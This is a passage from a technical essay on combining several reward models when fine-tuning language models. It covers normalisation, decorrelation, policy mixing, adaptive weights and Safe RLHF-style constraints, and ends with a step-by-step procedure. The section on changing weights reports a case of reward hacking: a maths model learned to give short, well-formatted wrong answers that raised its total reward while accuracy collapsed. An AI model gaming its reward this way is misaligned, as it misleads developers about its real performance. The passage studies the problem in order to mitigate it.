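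These results are weak evidence about learned reward models, because a program can check every reward in these tasks, while learned models give continuous scores that rarely tie exactly. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. GDPO did no better than adding the rewards. On one set of prompts, it scored 2.95 for usefulness and 3.44 for harmlessness, against 3.03 and 3.49 for the sum. Separate normalisation is probably most useful when the rewards have very different spreads, as in the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues.

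Dividing each aspect reward model's scores by their standard deviation within a group can also magnify noise. If all the songs for a prompt are about equally musical, their scores might range only from 0.70 to 0.71, mostly because of noise, but the division makes these differences count as much as differences between 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing by a typical standard deviation across many prompts would put the rewards on a common scale without magnifying the noise. Even then, equal weights would give a 57% accurate model as much influence as a 78% accurate one.

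### Rewards that overlap

If two reward models measure much the same thing, adding their scores counts it twice. Suppose a chatbot developer adds together rewards for empathy, trust and safety, all on the same scale. If the empathy and trust rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the safety reward is independent of both, the sum has a correlation of 0.84 with the empathy reward but only 0.47 with the safety reward.

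*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes whitening the rewards, which removes the correlations between them, before adding them up. In the example, this multiplies the empathy and trust scores by about 0.75. The new total has a correlation of 0.77 with empathy and 0.58 with safety, so whitening reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

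When there are only two rewards and they have equal variance, whitening multiplies both by the same number, so it can't change which outputs the policy favours. Bai and colleagues trained Meituan's LongCat-Flash on four tasks, three of which had only two rewards. The fourth, general writing, combined a preference model, written criteria and length. The method improved LongCat-Flash's writing and instruction following, but it also included a new way of normalising each reward, which may account for much of the improvement.

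*CorrGRPO*, from September 2026, makes a narrower change. It still adds the raw rewards, but divides the total by a number based on their correlations instead of by its standard deviation. This changes how much each prompt contributes to training but not the balance between rewards within a group, so a reward with a wide scale can still dominate the choice of output. In a test that again used rewards a program can check, a 7-billion-parameter coding model passed an average of 51.5% of problems with this method, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

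### Mixing policies instead of rewards

PRISM, a July 2026 method from Liang and colleagues, combines policies instead of adding rewards. It trains one policy for each reward, plus a "negative" policy that learns to produce outputs that fail on at least one reward. The policies share a single network, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. To generate text, the model adds the reward policies' scores for each possible next token, weighted as the developer chooses, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores.

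With the learned helpfulness and safety rewards, PRISM scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the summed rewards on the same prompts. Its lead was smaller on two other sets of prompts. The developer can also change the weights without another training run. But generating each token takes about as much computation as running one model per reward plus one more. PRISM doesn't make the reward models more accurate, and a policy trained on a near-chance musicality score would add little except noise to the mixture.

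### Weights that change during training

When rewards are combined with fixed weights, a model can raise its total reward by improving on an easy one while getting worse on a hard one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Over five training steps, the model learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, so its total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

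One remedy is to keep raising the weight on any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. This averaged 60.7% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for fixed weights, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 94% to 70%.

Automatic reweighting is riskier with learned reward models. A musicality score may be low or unstable because the reward model is poor, and the method would then give the least reliable score the most weight. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method that reduces the weight on rewards near their maximum. They concede that a reward below its maximum can't necessarily be improved, and note that nothing in the method forces the policy to keep its earlier gains.

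### A weighted sum or a constraint?

A constraint is a direct way to keep an aspect from falling too far. Instead of choosing a weight for lyric accuracy, the developer chooses a floor $b$ and trains the policy to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{music}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{lyrics}}] \ge b,$$

usually with a KL penalty as well. In practice, the algorithm maximises $r_{\text{music}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{lyrics}}$ and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. While average lyric accuracy is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises. Once the average is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls, and the policy can concentrate on musicality.

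*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to RLHF. Crowdworkers judged separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was less harmful. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harm, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a model on each set of judgements, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. After three rounds, human raters found the policy both more helpful and less harmful, and the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%. Some of this improvement came from new prompts that the researchers wrote between rounds to expose weaknesses.

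They also tried seven fixed weights on the harm score, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one aspect but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 still preferred the policy trained with the constraint.

In theory, a constraint can't achieve anything that the right fixed weight couldn't. With a KL penalty, the constrained problem has the same exact solution as a weighted sum that uses the final value of $\lambda$. The advantage that Dai and colleagues found must therefore come from adjusting the weight during training, or from not having tried the best fixed weight. A constraint is still useful in practice because developers often know what level of safety is acceptable, but rarely know how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

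An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, however, so it is unclear where to set a floor. Dai and colleagues solved this by also asking annotators whether each response was safe. They then trained the harm model to give safe responses negative scores and unsafe ones positive scores. Without such labels, a developer can set the floor at the starting policy's average score, which requires only that the aspect get no worse.

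A limit on the average also permits some very bad outputs. If 98 responses have a harm score of −1 and two have a score of 49, the average is zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes newer methods with stricter constraints, including one designed to satisfy the limit with high probability and one that constrains the whole distribution of scores.

The condition can also be applied to each output. When Liu, Dong and colleagues halved the weight on their length reward, the share of over-long answers barely changed, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A song developer could similarly reward musicality only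 when the singer gets the words right. The lyric-accuracy model would have to be very reliable, since any song it wrongly judged inaccurate would lose its entire musicality reward.

A constraint suits an aspect that has a minimum acceptable level, above which improvement matters little. Safety is the obvious example, and lyric accuracy may be another. A weighted sum suits aspects such as melody and arrangement, where listeners would accept a slightly worse melody for a better arrangement, or the reverse, however good each already is. A weak reward model is a poor basis for a constraint, because the policy can keep the score above the minimum while the true quality falls.

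### A procedure

1. **Check each reward model against its ceiling.** Use pairs of outputs from the current policy, judged on that aspect alone. For example, the 69.0% agreement on helpfulness in Dai and colleagues' study implies a ceiling between 69.0% and 80.8% for predicting one person's choice. Their first helpfulness model scored 78.1%. If the test labels were single choices from similar pairs, the model had covered at least 90% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, so there was little left to gain from improving it.

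2. **Drop or relabel aspects whose models are near chance.** If annotators agree on 75% of musicality pairs and the model scores 57%, the developer should collect more labels or train a better model. If annotators agree on only 55%, the ceiling is at most 66%, and a clearer definition or a narrower aspect is more likely to help.

3. **Set the weights.** Put the scores on a common scale, then multiply each aspect's importance by its reward model's corrected correlation. Set a floor for any aspect with a minimum acceptable level. Before training, estimate how each combined reward covaries with people's ratings of every aspect, and raise the weight on any aspect that would otherwise fall.

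4. **Try several sets of weights in short runs.** Small changes can matter, as Wu and colleagues found with the weight on relevance.

5. **Have people rate every aspect, including those without a reward.** *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends testing the behaviour that a combination of rewards produces, as well as the reliability of each part. People should compare the trained policy's outputs with the starting policy's, with different annotators for each aspect so that a generally better song doesn't win on everything. To judge variety, they need to see several outputs for the same prompt. About 400 decided comparisons per aspect give a margin of five percentage points. If an aspect has become worse, the new comparisons can also serve as training data for its reward model, with fresh pairs held out to test it.
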